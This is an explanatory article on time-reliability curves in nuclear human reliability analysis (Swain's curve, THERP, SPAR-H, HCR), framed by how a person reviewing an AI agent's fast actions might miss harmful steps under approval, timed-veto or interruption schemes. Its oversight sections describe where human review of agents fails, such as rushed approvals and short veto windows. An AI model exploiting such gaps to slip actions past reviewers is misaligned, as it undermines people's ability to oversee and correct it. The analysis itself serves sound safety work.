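# Time-reliability curves for human diagnosis and the review of fast AI outputs

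## What a time-reliability curve measures and why AI speed raises the question

A time-reliability curve shows how the probability that people fail at a task depends on the time they have to do it. Risk analysts at nuclear power plants use these curves mostly to estimate how likely operators are to fail to work out, from the alarms and gauges in the control room, what has gone wrong with a reactor before the core overheats. The curves are part of human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at safety-critical tasks. The main ones are Alan Swain's nominal diagnosis curve, which rests on expert judgement; the human cognitive reliability model, which rests on early timings of crews in simulators; and a correlation from experiments with licensed crews that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research body, ran in the 1980s. Swain's curve is more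 than forty years old but still widely used, according to *A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability* (Jung, Kim and Park, 2024).

People who supervise AI agents face a broadly similar task. An agent here means a program, built around an AI model, that takes actions such as running commands, moving files or sending messages. The time a person has to notice a wrong step and prevent harm is usually minutes or hours in a control room, but it can be a few seconds with an agent.

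### Why a risk model needs a number for the operators

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a plant might suffer core damage by combining the failure probabilities of its parts. The analyst starts from an upset, such as the loss of the pumps that normally feed water to the steam generators, and draws a branching diagram of what has to work next. Some branch points depend on equipment, and engineers can usually work out those probabilities from engineering knowledge alone. Others depend on an operator's action, and the calculation then has to include the probability that the operator fails, as Boring (2012) explains in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*. This human error probability is the chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task on one occasion.

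*P-203* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives an example. If a plant loses both its normal and its emergency feedwater, the crew can still cool the core by opening a relief valve and pumping in water at high pressure. The course's sample model puts the probability that the operators fail to start this cooling at 0.006, or 0.04 if the reactor has also failed to shut down. Such probabilities can greatly change the estimated risk. If some combination of equipment failures would damage the core once in 10,000 years of operation without crew action, and the crew fails to recover one time in ten, the estimate drops to once in 100,000 years, a tenfold improvement that comes entirely from the number for the crew.

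Such numbers first came from weapons factories. Swain, of Sandia Laboratories, presented a technique for predicting human error rates at a symposium in 1962, and *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) set out an early version. His group spent the 1960s collecting error data, mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. By 1975 he had applied the technique to reactors in the NRC's Reactor Safety Study, the commission's first attempt to put figures on accident risk. Observers can count errors in assembly work because it repeats, but serious reactor accidents are very rare, and Boring notes that analysts have often had to use expert judgement in place of the missing records.

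The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania followed in March 1979. In Boring and Gertman's account, a minor malfunction shut the reactor down, a relief valve stuck open, and the indicator lights did not show the valve's true position. Much of the cooling water escaped. The operators' training had stressed never letting the pressurizer (the tank that controls the cooling water's pressure) fill completely, so they cut off the flow that was replacing the lost water. Part of the core melted. The crew did what it meant to do, but it had misunderstood the plant's condition.

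A table of slips and skipped steps is little help in understanding a failure like that. Swain and Guttmann (1980) issued a draft of their method for comment the following year as *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final version of 1983 was partly a response to the accident. EPRI meanwhile began research into what Boring and Gertman call the "front-end" cognitive portion of an event, meaning the crew's thinking before anyone touches a control. Time was a natural quantity to build on because engineers can calculate from the physics how long a reactor will last without cooling, and it seems reasonable that a crew with an hour to think will fail less often than a crew with five minutes.

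### Cue, response time and time available

Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, split an operator's recovery from an accident into two phases. In the diagnosis phase the crew realises that something is wrong with a critical quantity, such as the reactor's power or water level, and decides what to do. In the action phase it does it. Time-reliability curves usually cover only the diagnosis, and analysts take the probability of botching the action from other tables. An invented accident shows how the clock runs:

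| Minutes after the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A pump fails |
| 2 | An alarm sounds: this is the cue |
| 10 | The crew reaches the correct diagnosis |
| 22 | Last moment at which starting the repair still helps, since the repair takes 8 minutes |
| 30 | Damage begins |

The cue is the alarm, reading or other signal that starts the clock. Response time runs from the cue to the correct diagnosis or action, and the diagnosis here takes 8 minutes. Time available runs from the cue to the last moment a response can help. That is 20 minutes, because the plant's limit is 30 minutes, the alarm comes 2 minutes late and the repair takes 8.

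A crew's measured response time can depend greatly on which cue starts the clock. *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* (Boring, Shirley and colleagues, 2014) reproduces crew timings from EPRI's experiments, including a task in which the crew has to switch the emergency cooling pumps to a new source of water after a pipe break. The typical time was 2,905 seconds from the reactor's shutdown, but 131 seconds from the storage tank reading that is the crew's cue to switch. Reading a probability off a curve therefore requires measuring time from the same cue that was used to build the curve.

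### The general formula

Write T for the response time, which varies from crew to crew, and t for the time available. Then

P(late response) = P(T > t).

A time-reliability curve is a plot of this probability against t. Ten invented crews, all facing the same simulated accident, are enough to draw a crude one:

| Crew | Response time (minutes) | With 10 minutes available | With 20 minutes available |
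|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | in time | in time |
| 2 | 5 | in time | in time |
| 3 | 6 | in time | in time |
| 4 | 7 | in time | in time |
| 5 | 8 | in time | in time |
| 6 | 9 | in time | in time |
| 7 | 11 | late | in time |
| 8 | 13 | late | in time |
| 9 | 17 | late | in time |
| 10 | 25 | late | late |

With 10 minutes available, four crews in ten are late, so the estimated probability of a late response is 0.4. It falls to 0.2 with 15 minutes and 0.1 with 20 minutes. The median response time is 8.5 minutes.

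The mean response time in the table is 10.5 minutes. Three of the ten crews would miss a limit of 12 minutes, but an analyst who compared only the mean with that limit might conclude that the crews would manage. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, a 2024 conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, makes the same point about current practice, where a single figure for the time required can mask the risk from differences between crews.

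The time available can also vary, since a large leak leaves less time than a small one. The formula still holds, but t is now a random quantity like T. If half of all accidents leave 10 minutes and half leave 20, the probability of a late response is the average of 0.4 and 0.1, or 0.25. Reading the table at the average time of 15 minutes would give 0.2, which is too low. If the time available varies continuously, the average becomes an integral over all its possible values. Slides from the NRC on its current method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), describe this combination of the two distributions.

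None of the ten crews is late when 30 minutes are available, but that does not make the probability of a late response zero. If the true rate were 26 per cent, all ten crews would still respond in time about once in twenty tries. Risk models need figures like the 0.006 above. Observing such a rate directly would require running many hundreds of crews on one accident, which no simulator programme does. So analysts fit a smooth curve to the times they have, or draw one by judgement, and read the probability off its far end. A large part of the dispute about each of these curves is over how much to trust that far end.

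### Late responses and wrong judgements

The formula covers late responses, where the correct response does not come within the time available, but not wrong judgements, where a person responds in time but has reached the wrong conclusion. Suppose crew 3 was quick because it misidentified the leaking steam generator and closed the wrong valves. Its six minutes would then not be a response time as defined above, and an analyst who entered the figure in the table would be counting a failure as a success.

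Taking both together,

P(failure) = P(late response) + P(response in time) × P(wrong judgement, given a response in time).

With 15 minutes available, and a wrong judgement in one timely response out of twenty, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. Give the same crews several hours and lateness all but disappears, while the 0.05 may stay where it was. IDHEAS keeps separate terms for insufficient time and for cognitive error. Boring and Gertman attach a blunt caption to the curves from EPRI's experiments: "Non-Response Probability: Not an HEP!" (HEP is the human error probability.)

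Their course also teaches a companion method for cases in which time is not the limit. The analyst answers yes-or-no questions about eight ways a diagnosis can go wrong, including a misread gauge, a skipped step in a procedure and misleading information. The worst branch for misleading information has an error probability of 1.0, however much time the crew has. It applies when the readings differ from what the procedure describes and the crew has had neither a warning nor any training that would help. The accident at Three Mile Island did much to encourage the development of time-reliability curves, but its operators were much closer to this case than to running out of time, because a valve light did not show the valve's position.

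### Three ways to oversee an AI agent

The review window is the time a person has to check an AI action. What determines its length depends on which of three basic oversight arrangements the designers have chosen.

Under approval, an action waits until a person allows it, with no time limit. A late response delays the action, which does harm only if the action was urgent, so the dangerous failure is approving something harmful. Workload can still put the reviewer under time pressure. A reviewer who must clear 400 requests in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve some without reading them fully. A timing log would record those approvals as prompt, and the formula for lateness would miss the failure.

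Under a timed veto, the action waits for a period set by the designer and then goes ahead unless someone has objected. P(T > t) applies directly here, because if the reviewer responds too late, the action goes ahead unchecked. As with the reactor crew, the useful part of the window is shorter than the countdown. The keystroke-level model, a set of standard times for using a computer that Boring and colleagues describe, allows 0.40 seconds to move a hand to the mouse, 1.10 to point at a target, 0.20 to press and 1.35 for mental preparation. Stopping an action by mouse therefore takes about three seconds once the reviewer knows that it should be stopped. If the countdown is 30 seconds and the reviewer takes 5 to notice it, about 22 seconds remain for reading and deciding.

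Under interruption, the agent proceeds at once and a person may stop it or undo what it has done. The time available depends on how long the harm can still be prevented or reversed. If a backup keeps a deleted file for a week, the person has a week to restore it. A payment can be stopped until the bank releases the money, and a confidential message can't be taken back once it reaches an outsider. This arrangement is the most like a reactor accident, in which the process is already running and the crew tries to intervene in time. If the harm is complete before anyone sees the first sign of it, no curve is needed, because the time available is zero and the probability of a late response is 1.

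Some control-room responses are very short. The timings that Boring and colleagues reproduce run from a typical 16 seconds, for shutting down a reactor by hand when the automatic shutdown has failed, to about 48 minutes after reactor shutdown, for switching the emergency cooling pumps to a new source of water. In an NRC document, analysts also applied the general formula to a short window, plotting the estimated time required in a confined-space scenario against a limit of 60 seconds. P(T > t) can be calculated for five seconds as well as for five hours, but the distribution of T is doubtful for a reviewer checking an AI agent's actions. The crews behind the published curves were trained operators who knew their plant and had an alarm or a reading to start from. An agent's reviewer may get an identical notice for every action, harmless or not, and may never have seen the kind of mistake that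 matters. It is therefore unclear whether curves made for crews with minutes or hours can give a believable probability for a check that must be done in seconds.

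## Expert judgement: Swain's nominal diagnosis curve

Swain's curve is the oldest of the three main time-reliability curves and the simplest to use. It is part of the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP), a larger method that Swain and Guttmann set out in its final form in their 1983 handbook. The curve deals with the crew's thinking, whereas much of THERP deals with small acts such as misreading a gauge or skipping a valve on a list.

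### From stress to thinking time

Analysts had linked error to time well before 1983. A US Air Force technique for modelling error as a function of time dates from 1969, according to Kelly and Boring's NRC training course, *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2009). The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave failure probabilities for crews facing a large pipe break. Failure was almost certain in the first minute, and its probability fell to 0.9 after five minutes, 0.1 after thirty and 0.01 after several hours. The study's analysts attributed this decline mainly to stress easing as the plant settles down.

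In their 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann reprinted the study's general error rates and discussed the large pipe break in a chapter on stress. The draft had chapters on alarms, displays, valves and written procedures but none on diagnosis, so the curve must have entered the handbook between 1980 and 1983.

Hall, Fragola and Wreathall supplied much of the missing idea in *Post Event Human Decision Errors* (1982), a report for the NRC. Their operator action tree has three branch points after an upset: whether the crew notices the event, diagnoses it correctly, and carries out the right response. They made the chance of failure depend only on the time available for diagnosis. Using time as a proxy for everything else that might trouble the crew makes the method quick but hides the reasons for a failure.

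The numbers in Swain's version came from a consensus of experts. Boring and colleagues trace the curve to a procedures guide for a planned NRC programme that would have required many licensed plants to carry out risk assessments. They write that the curve is not based on data and repeat an earlier description of its timings as "highly speculative", but according to a Korean paper on the curve, some simulator data guided the experts.

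THERP's reputation may explain part of the confusion. Kelly and Boring describe the method as resting on expert estimates and on data from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, and the 1980 draft lists plant simulators among its sources. But the draft those sources supported had no diagnosis curve. The two accounts are also easy to reconcile if the experts had seen some simulator timings when they placed the early part of the curve but did not fit the curve to them.

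The curve's values from about half an hour onwards are the experts' judgement, because no simulator programme ran enough crews to observe such low failure rates.

### The table

"Nominal" means the values are for ordinary conditions, before any adjustment. The table below gives the medians and error factors as analysts usually quote them, and the bounds calculated from them. The last column gives a more pessimistic screening curve from the same handbook.

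| Minutes available | Nominal median | Error factor | Lower bound | Upper bound | Screening median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | none | none | none | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 30 | 0.000003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.00001 | 30 | 0.0000003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

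Between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra ten minutes cuts the probability of failure tenfold. After that the probability falls much more slowly, dropping only tenfold from one hour to one day.

Analysts first run the risk model with the screening values, which are pessimistic. If an accident adds almost nothing to the total risk even with these values, they can stop analyzing it. Otherwise, they estimate the crew's chances more carefully with the nominal values.

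### Two lognormal distributions

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. Response times often look like this, because most crews finish fairly close together and a few take very much longer. With m for the median response time, sigma for the spread of the logarithm and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of a late response is

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − ln m) / sigma).

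Boring and colleagues describe Swain's curve as lognormal in time, a description that fits the table closely up to thirty minutes but not at later times. The table's values at 10 and 20 minutes give m of about 4.3 minutes and sigma of about 0.66. With these, the formula gives 0.99 at one minute and 0.0017 at thirty, close to the table's 1.0 and 0.001. At sixty minutes it gives about 0.00003, a third of the table's figure. At 1,500 minutes it gives less than one in a billion billion, while the table has one in 100,000.

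The experts evidently did not believe in a pure lognormal at the far end, and they were surely right, because some crew will eventually hold on to a wrong idea for hours. But without a pure lognormal, no formula fixes the level at which the curve flattens. The 1980 draft's heading "Relative Unimportance of Assumed Distributions" may be fair for the middle of a range of human performance, but not for a tail, where two reasonable assumptions can give probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude.

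The error factor belongs to a different lognormal distribution, which describes the experts' uncertainty about the probability itself. The upper bound is the median multiplied by the error factor, and the lower bound is the median divided by it. The interval between them is meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. At 30 minutes, the experts' best guess is one failure in 1,000, but they consider anything from one in 10,000 to one in 100 plausible.

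Because such a distribution leans towards high values, its mean is larger than its median. For an error factor F the ratio is

mean / median = exp(s² / 2), with s = ln F / 1.645.

With an error factor of 10 the mean is about 2.7 times the median, and with an error factor of 30 it is about 8.5 times the median. So the mean probability is about 0.0027 at 30 minutes and 0.00085 at 60. The median falls tenfold over that half hour and the mean only about threefold, because the experts were much less sure of the later value. An analyst who enters the medians in a risk calculation that needs means will make the crew look more reliable than the experts thought it was.

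### Adjusting for training and for a second event

The bounds also have another use. Boring and colleagues point out that the curve itself takes no account of factors such as the operators' expertise. Training enters only through a rule for choosing between the median and the bounds:

- The analyst takes the upper bound if the crews' training does not cover the event, if they have not practised it since they qualified, or if interviews show that some operators do not recognise its pattern of alarms.
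- The lower bound is for a well-known type of accident that the crews practise in the simulator, provided that interviews show that all of them recognise it and know what to do.
- In all other cases the analyst keeps the median.

This choice can matter as much as the time available. With 20 minutes available, the failure probability is 0.1 for a crew at the upper bound and 0.001 for one at the lower bound. In the steep part of the curve, a crew would need 20 more minutes to lower the probability by the same factor of 100. Two analysts who interview the same operators may reasonably disagree about which rule applies.

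A second fault may set off its own alarms while the crew is still working on the first. The analyst then adds ten minutes to the time needed for the second diagnosis, so its failure probability is 1.0 at 10 minutes, 0.1 at 20 and 0.01 at 30. A third fault adds ten minutes more. This amounts to assuming that the crew diagnoses faults one at a time and spends ten minutes on each. The assumption is crude, because two faults can share a cause that makes both easier to diagnose, or mask each other's symptoms and make both much harder to diagnose.

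### A figure for the whole crew

Each value in the table is the joint probability that the whole control room team fails to reach the diagnosis. If three operators would each miss a diagnosis one time in ten, and they failed independently, all three would miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But operators in the same room are not independent, because they read the same gauges and had the same training. Kelly and Boring also give the example of stressed operators who leave decisions to the shift supervisor.

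THERP has five levels of dependence for this, from zero to complete. At high dependence, if one person has failed, the next fails with probability (1 + p)/2, where p is the next person's error probability without dependence. The three operators then all fail with probability 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.03, thirty times the probability if they were independent.

Analysts who use the curve don't need this calculation because the experts judged the team as a whole. Multiplying the curve's value by a further factor for each extra operator would count the same help twice. Under the handbook's assumptions, a supervisor also joins the team in the first few minutes and a technical adviser by about a quarter of an hour. Part of the curve's early fall therefore comes from more people arriving, so the curve does not describe someone working alone, as a person reviewing an AI agent's actions may be.

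### When the clock starts

Swain measures time from a compelling signal that something is wrong, usually a pattern of alarms, and assumes that the crew is certain to notice it. THERP has separate tables for failing to respond to alarms and for missing an abnormal gauge that has no alarm.

Boring and colleagues describe the curve as measuring time from the abnormal event. When alarms sound within seconds of a fault, counting from the event or from the alarm gives nearly the same answer, but a slow leak might not trigger an alarm for 15 minutes.

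An example with invented figures shows how much can depend on this. A plant loses all its feedwater, and the crew must start the alternative cooling described earlier. The engineers calculate that the cooling must begin within 40 minutes of the loss to help. The alarms form a clear pattern after 2 minutes, and starting the cooling takes 8 minutes.

1. The time available for diagnosis is 40 − 2 − 8 = 30 minutes.
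2. The median at 30 minutes is 0.001, with an error factor of 10.
3. Every crew practises this event in its regular simulator sessions, but one operator is hazy about the alarm pattern when interviewed. The lower bound is therefore ruled out. The analyst decides that one hazy answer does not justify the upper bound and keeps the median.
4. The probability of a failed diagnosis is 0.001, with bounds of 0.0001 and 0.01 and a mean of about 0.0027.
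5. Suppose that other THERP tables give 0.004 for a mistake in carrying out the action. The total is then about 0.005 using medians, most of it from the action.

If the alarms do not form a clear pattern until minute 12, 20 minutes remain for diagnosis, and its probability of failure rises to 0.01, which is higher than the action's. An analyst who mistakenly counted from the loss of feedwater would allow 32 minutes and read about 0.0008 from the curve, less than a tenth of the correct figure for the same crew and accident.

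A stricter interviewer in step 3 might have chosen the upper bound, which is also 0.01. Either a late alarm or a doubtful interview can therefore raise the estimate tenfold, but the analyst can measure only the alarm's timing from the plant.

### Shorter versions and present use

THERP takes a specialist a lot of work. Swain (1987), in *Accident Sequence Evaluation Program*, produced a shortened version that systems analysts could apply themselves. Analysts call it ASEP, after the NRC-funded programme that tried it out. Kelly and Boring describe it as an easier form of THERP, with simplified tables and separate guidance for errors made before an accident, such as leaving a valve shut after maintenance, and errors made during one. ASEP keeps THERP's distinction between screening and nominal values.

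The ASEP analyst also finds the time for diagnosis by subtracting the time needed for the actions, so any error in the estimated action time changes the diagnosis time by the same amount. If the analyst allows 5 minutes for valves that really take 15, a crew with 20 minutes to diagnose is credited with 30, and its estimated chance of failure is a tenth of what the curve gives for 20 minutes.

In an assessment for the NRC, Gore, Dukelow, Mitts and Nicholson, of Pacific Northwest Laboratory, later checked some of ASEP's numbers against operators' performance in the simulator part of their requalification examinations. They looked at how individuals performed critical tasks after diagnosis, so they did not test the curve itself.

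Another descendant of THERP is SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC developed for its own plant risk models. Its starting probability for a diagnosis is 0.01, which the analyst multiplies by a factor for the time available. The factors in Kelly and Boring's course reproduce Swain's medians exactly:

| Time available in SPAR-H | Factor | Diagnosis failure probability | Minutes with the same median on Swain's curve |
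|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | failure certain | 1.0 | 1 |
| Barely adequate | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Extra | 0.1 | 0.001 | 30 |
| Expansive | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 60 |

SPAR-H's time categories are relative to the task, so "barely adequate" means little time for the task in hand, while Swain's curve gives the same probability of failure at 10 minutes for an easy diagnosis as for a hard one. SPAR-H also treats its probabilities as means, while THERP's are medians. A median of 0.01 with an error factor of 10 has a mean of about 0.027, so a printed 0.01 represents somewhat better crew performance in SPAR-H than in THERP.

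Kelly and Boring report that by 2009 the NRC had such a risk model for each plant at full power. Boring and colleagues note that EPRI's software for human reliability analysis includes most of the methods that EPRI and the NRC developed. An analyst may therefore be using Swain's numbers without having read the handbook.

### What agreement among experts is worth

A curve that experts agree on is good evidence of what experienced people believed at the time. Their belief deserves some weight, since people who had watched many crews in control rooms and simulators probably knew that five minutes is too short to diagnose a confusing accident and that an hour is usually plenty. An analyst can use the curve to put accidents in a sensible order and to avoid assuming that a crew will always succeed.

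Swain's curve can't show that one crew in 1,000 fails after half an hour. The probabilities in its table fall in exact powers of ten at round numbers of minutes, a pattern more typical of judgements than of measurements. Kelly and Boring warn that experts in a subject may be poor at producing probabilities, that one member may dominate a group, and that a group can struggle to reach consensus. Experts who agree may still write down different numbers, they add, because they use the scale differently. They advise against an "exaggerated illusion of precision" and against letting an expert's number replace measured data. Wide error factors help only partly, because the same experts chose them.

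The more serious weakness is that the curve keeps falling. A crew with a wrong diagnosis counts as failing until it corrects itself, so the curve implies that crews nearly always correct a wrong diagnosis if they have enough time. At Three Mile Island, a valve light misled the crew, and about two hours and twenty minutes passed before someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. The curve's median failure probability for that much time is roughly 0.00005. Extra time alone did little to help that crew, though a single accident can't refute a probability, especially an accident that people remember because it went wrong.

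Because of problems like this, the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) concludes that a simple time-reliability curve is not appropriate by itself when a decision requires examining why people might fail, since the curve uses time as a stand-in for every cause. Swain's curve can't help a plant decide whether to replace a confusing display, for example, because it gives the same estimate for the old display and the new one.

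Analysts kept using the curve anyway. It needs one main input, which engineers can calculate, and two analysts who agree on that input and on the crews' training will get the same answer. The curve came as part of THERP, a complete method that Kelly and Boring call historically the most widely used. They say THERP validates as well as any other method or better, though this judgement covers the method as a whole. Leaving diagnosis out of a risk model was not a neutral alternative either, because that in effect sets its chance of failure to zero.

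## A model fitted to early simulator timings: human cognitive reliability

Swain's curve does not account for how hard a diagnosis is, but the human cognitive reliability model (HCR) does so by measuring time in multiples of the median response time. Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic proposed HCR in 1984 in *Human Cognitive Reliability Model for PRA Analysis*, a report for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology. Part II* (Moieni, Spurgin and Singh, 1994) reports that EPRI had funded research on human reliability since 1982.

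The central hypothesis is that response times for different tasks look alike once the analyst divides them by each task's median. Suppose half of all crews finish one task within a minute and another within 20 minutes. If the two tasks demand the same type of thinking, the same share of crews should take more than twice the median, which is 2 minutes for one task and 40 for the other. The ratios of response time to median then follow one of only three curves.

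If the hypothesis is true, analysts can pool timings from different tasks, and for a new accident they need only the median response time and the right curve.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

The three curves correspond to three types of behaviour that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished:

- **Skill-based** behaviour is a practised, nearly automatic response to a familiar signal, such as pressing the shutdown button when a well-known alarm sounds.
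- **Rule-based** behaviour means recognising a situation and applying a rule for it, either from memory or from a written procedure. A crew that identifies a leaking steam generator and works through the procedure for it is behaving this way.
- **Knowledge-based** behaviour is what remains when no rule fits. The crew has to reason from its understanding of how the plant works, for instance when several instruments contradict one another.

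The name "knowledge-based" can mislead, because these responses are the slowest and least certain. According to Jae's *A New Human Reliability Analysis Method Using Dynamics Concept*, the analyst picks the response type with a short series of questions, including whether the task is routine and whether a written procedure covers it.

### The formula

With t for the time available and m for the median response time, the probability of a late response is

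P(T > t) = exp(−[(t/m − B) / A]^C) when t/m is greater than B, and 1 otherwise.

This is a three-parameter Weibull distribution, which engineers often use to model component lifetimes. B is the shift, the point where the curve begins to fall from 1. A is the scale, which stretches the curve along the time axis, and C is the shape, which controls how fast the tail drops.

| Type of behaviour | Scale A | Shift B | Shape C |
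|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Half of all crews respond within the median time, so each curve must give 0.5 when t equals m. For rule-based behaviour, (1 − 0.6)/0.601 is 0.666, which raised to the power 0.9 is 0.693, and exp(−0.693) is 0.50. The other two curves also give 0.50. This requirement determines the scale once the shift and shape are known, so each curve has only two free coefficients. A must equal (1 − B)/(ln 2)^(1/C), and the three scales in the table agree with this to the last printed digit.

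The formula gives these probabilities of a late response:

| Time available, in medians | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.031 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.00000004 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |

Extending the time from two medians to five cuts the probability of a late response about tenfold for knowledge-based behaviour, nearly fiftyfold for rule-based behaviour and 400,000-fold for skill-based behaviour. For skill-based behaviour, about one crew in 22 million would be late at five medians. This means only that slowness no longer matters. It is not a credible estimate of how often crews fail, since a crew will miss an alarm or misread a label far more often than that.

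The chance of a late response in a 30-minute window now depends on the task. For a rule-based task, it is about 0.0007 if the median response time is 5 minutes and 0.031 if the median is 10 minutes. The formula contains no unit of time, so an analyst can apply it as easily to a task with a median of 10 seconds as to one with a median of 10 minutes. Whether the curves still hold at 10 seconds depends on the data behind them.

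### No credit for very short windows

Below the shift, the probability of a late response is 1. If the median time is 10 minutes, a crew in the model has no chance of finishing a skill-based task in under 7 minutes, a rule-based task in under 6 or a knowledge-based task in under 5. For all three types of behaviour, the modelled chance of success is zero below half the median time.

Some minimum is sensible, since people need time to read a display and move a hand. But the model sets the minimum at a fixed fraction of the median, so it grows with the difficulty of the task, and the model allows no chance that a crew guesses right at once. The ten invented crews described earlier had a median of 8.5 minutes, and the fastest took 4. That time is plausible, but it is 0.47 of the median, which is below the minimum on all three curves.

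For a risk analyst, this error is conservative because it can only make people look slower than they are. But the model describes the fastest people poorly, and a 90 per cent chance of failure may call for a different decision from certain failure.

### Correcting the median

The median for a task may come from simulator runs, from interviews with operators or from expert judgement. The analyst then adjusts it for three performance shaping factors, the conditions that make people faster or slower:

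adjusted median = nominal median × (1 + K1) × (1 + K2) × (1 + K3).

K1 represents the operators' experience, K2 their stress and K3 the quality of the displays and controls. The usual values are:

| Factor | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| K1, experience | Expert | −0.22 |
| | Average training | 0 |
| | Novice | 0.44 |
| K2, stress | Grave emergency | 0.44 |
| | Potential emergency | 0.28 |
| | Active, no emergency | 0 |
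| | Low activity, low vigilance | 0.28 |
| K3, displays and controls | Excellent | −0.22 |
| | Good | 0 |
| | Fair | 0.44 |
| | Poor | 0.78 |
| | Extremely poor | 0.92 |

In this scheme a crew with too little to do is slowed as much as a crew in a potential emergency. The adjusted median ranges from about 0.6 times the nominal one for the best combination to about 4 times for the worst.

Suppose a rule-based diagnosis has a nominal median of 4 minutes and the crew has 12. The available time is three times the median, and the probability of a late response is 0.031. If the event is a potential emergency and the displays are only fair, the median becomes 4 × 1.28 × 1.44, or about 7.4 minutes. The 12 minutes are now only 1.6 times the median, and the probability rises to 0.20.

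The corrections stretch the curve along the time axis but never move a task from one curve to another. Jae objects that they sometimes should, because an operator under high stress may forget a rule and have to reason from scratch. Stress then turns rule-based into knowledge-based behaviour as well as slowing it. In the example above, that change would raise the probability from 0.20 to about 0.27. The increase is modest because the window is short, but with a window of five adjusted medians the same change would raise the probability sevenfold.

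In *Reliability Analysis*, a thesis that reviews twenty methods, Mafu (2017) also finds three factors too few. The analyst can account for fatigue or a badly organised crew, for example, only by stretching one of the three to cover it.

### How little data can settle

The coefficients were fitted to a small set of early simulator timings. Jae calls the model empirical and says its data came from simulators, but does not give the number of crews or tasks. The sample size matters because the curves are close together at the times when crews usually finish and far apart in the tail.

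The ten invented crews can show this. The table compares the share of them that were late with the two slower curves, using their median of 8.5 minutes:

| Minutes available | Share of the ten crews late | Rule-based curve | Knowledge-based curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 42.5 (five medians) | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |

Both curves fit about equally well up to 20 minutes, where a difference of one crew would change the observed share by more than the gap between the curves. At five times the median time the curves differ sevenfold, but ten crews would probably all respond in time under either curve. Pooling many tasks gives more ratios of time to median, but only helps if the tasks share a curve, which is the hypothesis the data are supposed to test.

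Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh's *Latent Factor Models and Analyses for Operator Response Times* analyses response times from simulator experiments with a model in which each case can have its own average and spread. This model represents differences between accidents more faithfully than HCR, but it needs timings for every accident of interest. HCR permits only three spreads, but it can make a prediction for an accident that no crew has practised.

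### A test against simulator timings in 1990

In *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model*, Dolby (1990) compared the model with timings of operators responding to an abnormal event in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room driven by a computer model of the plant. Dolby reported that the timings agreed with the model's basic framework. This support is encouraging but limited, because a case study of one event can hardly show that three curves cover all events.

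His main criticism was that the choice of behaviour type depends on the analyst's judgement and the results were very sensitive to it. In the example with a 4-minute median and 12 minutes available, the estimate before any correction is 0.0003 for skill-based behaviour, 0.031 for rule-based and 0.081 for knowledge-based. If one analyst classed the task as skill-based and another as knowledge-based, their estimates would differ by a factor of about 240. Mafu puts the possible error from a wrong assignment at up to a hundredfold. In the formula, the gap between skill-based and knowledge-based estimates reaches a hundredfold when the time available is about 2.75 times the median, and grows well beyond that with more time.

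Sorting tasks correctly may not be possible. Jae cites a benchmark study in which crews' responses did not fall neatly into any one of the three types. This is plausible, because a crew may recognise an alarm by habit, follow a procedure for ten minutes and then find that it doesn't fit the situation. The model has to treat all of that as one type of behaviour.

Dolby also questioned the methods for estimating the median, particularly when an analyst applies simulator measurements to the real plant. He drew partly on what operators told him about how their behaviour differed between the two. One likely difference is that crews expect something to go wrong in a simulator session but not on an ordinary night shift.

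A small error in the median can change the estimate a great deal. If the true median in the plant is 5 minutes instead of 4, a crew with 12 minutes has 2.4 medians instead of 3. The estimated probability of non-response then rises about elevenfold for skill-based behaviour, a little more than doubles for rule-based behaviour and rises by about 60 per cent for knowledge-based behaviour. The estimate is therefore most sensitive to such errors for the best-practised tasks, where the model gives the lowest probabilities.

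Both weak points come from relying on judgement, which is hard to avoid in this field. Kohlhepp (2005), in *Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments*, calls engineering judgement a key element of any human reliability analysis, because data are scarce. HCR has a firmer basis in observation than Swain's curve, but analysts using HCR can disagree more because it leaves them more to decide.

### What a late response leaves out

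The model covers only responses that come too late. Mafu lists misdiagnosis and deliberate rule-breaking among the failures it leaves out, so an analyst has to add probabilities for them from another method. This is a particular problem for rule-based behaviour, because a crew can quickly apply the wrong rule, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut off the cooling water.

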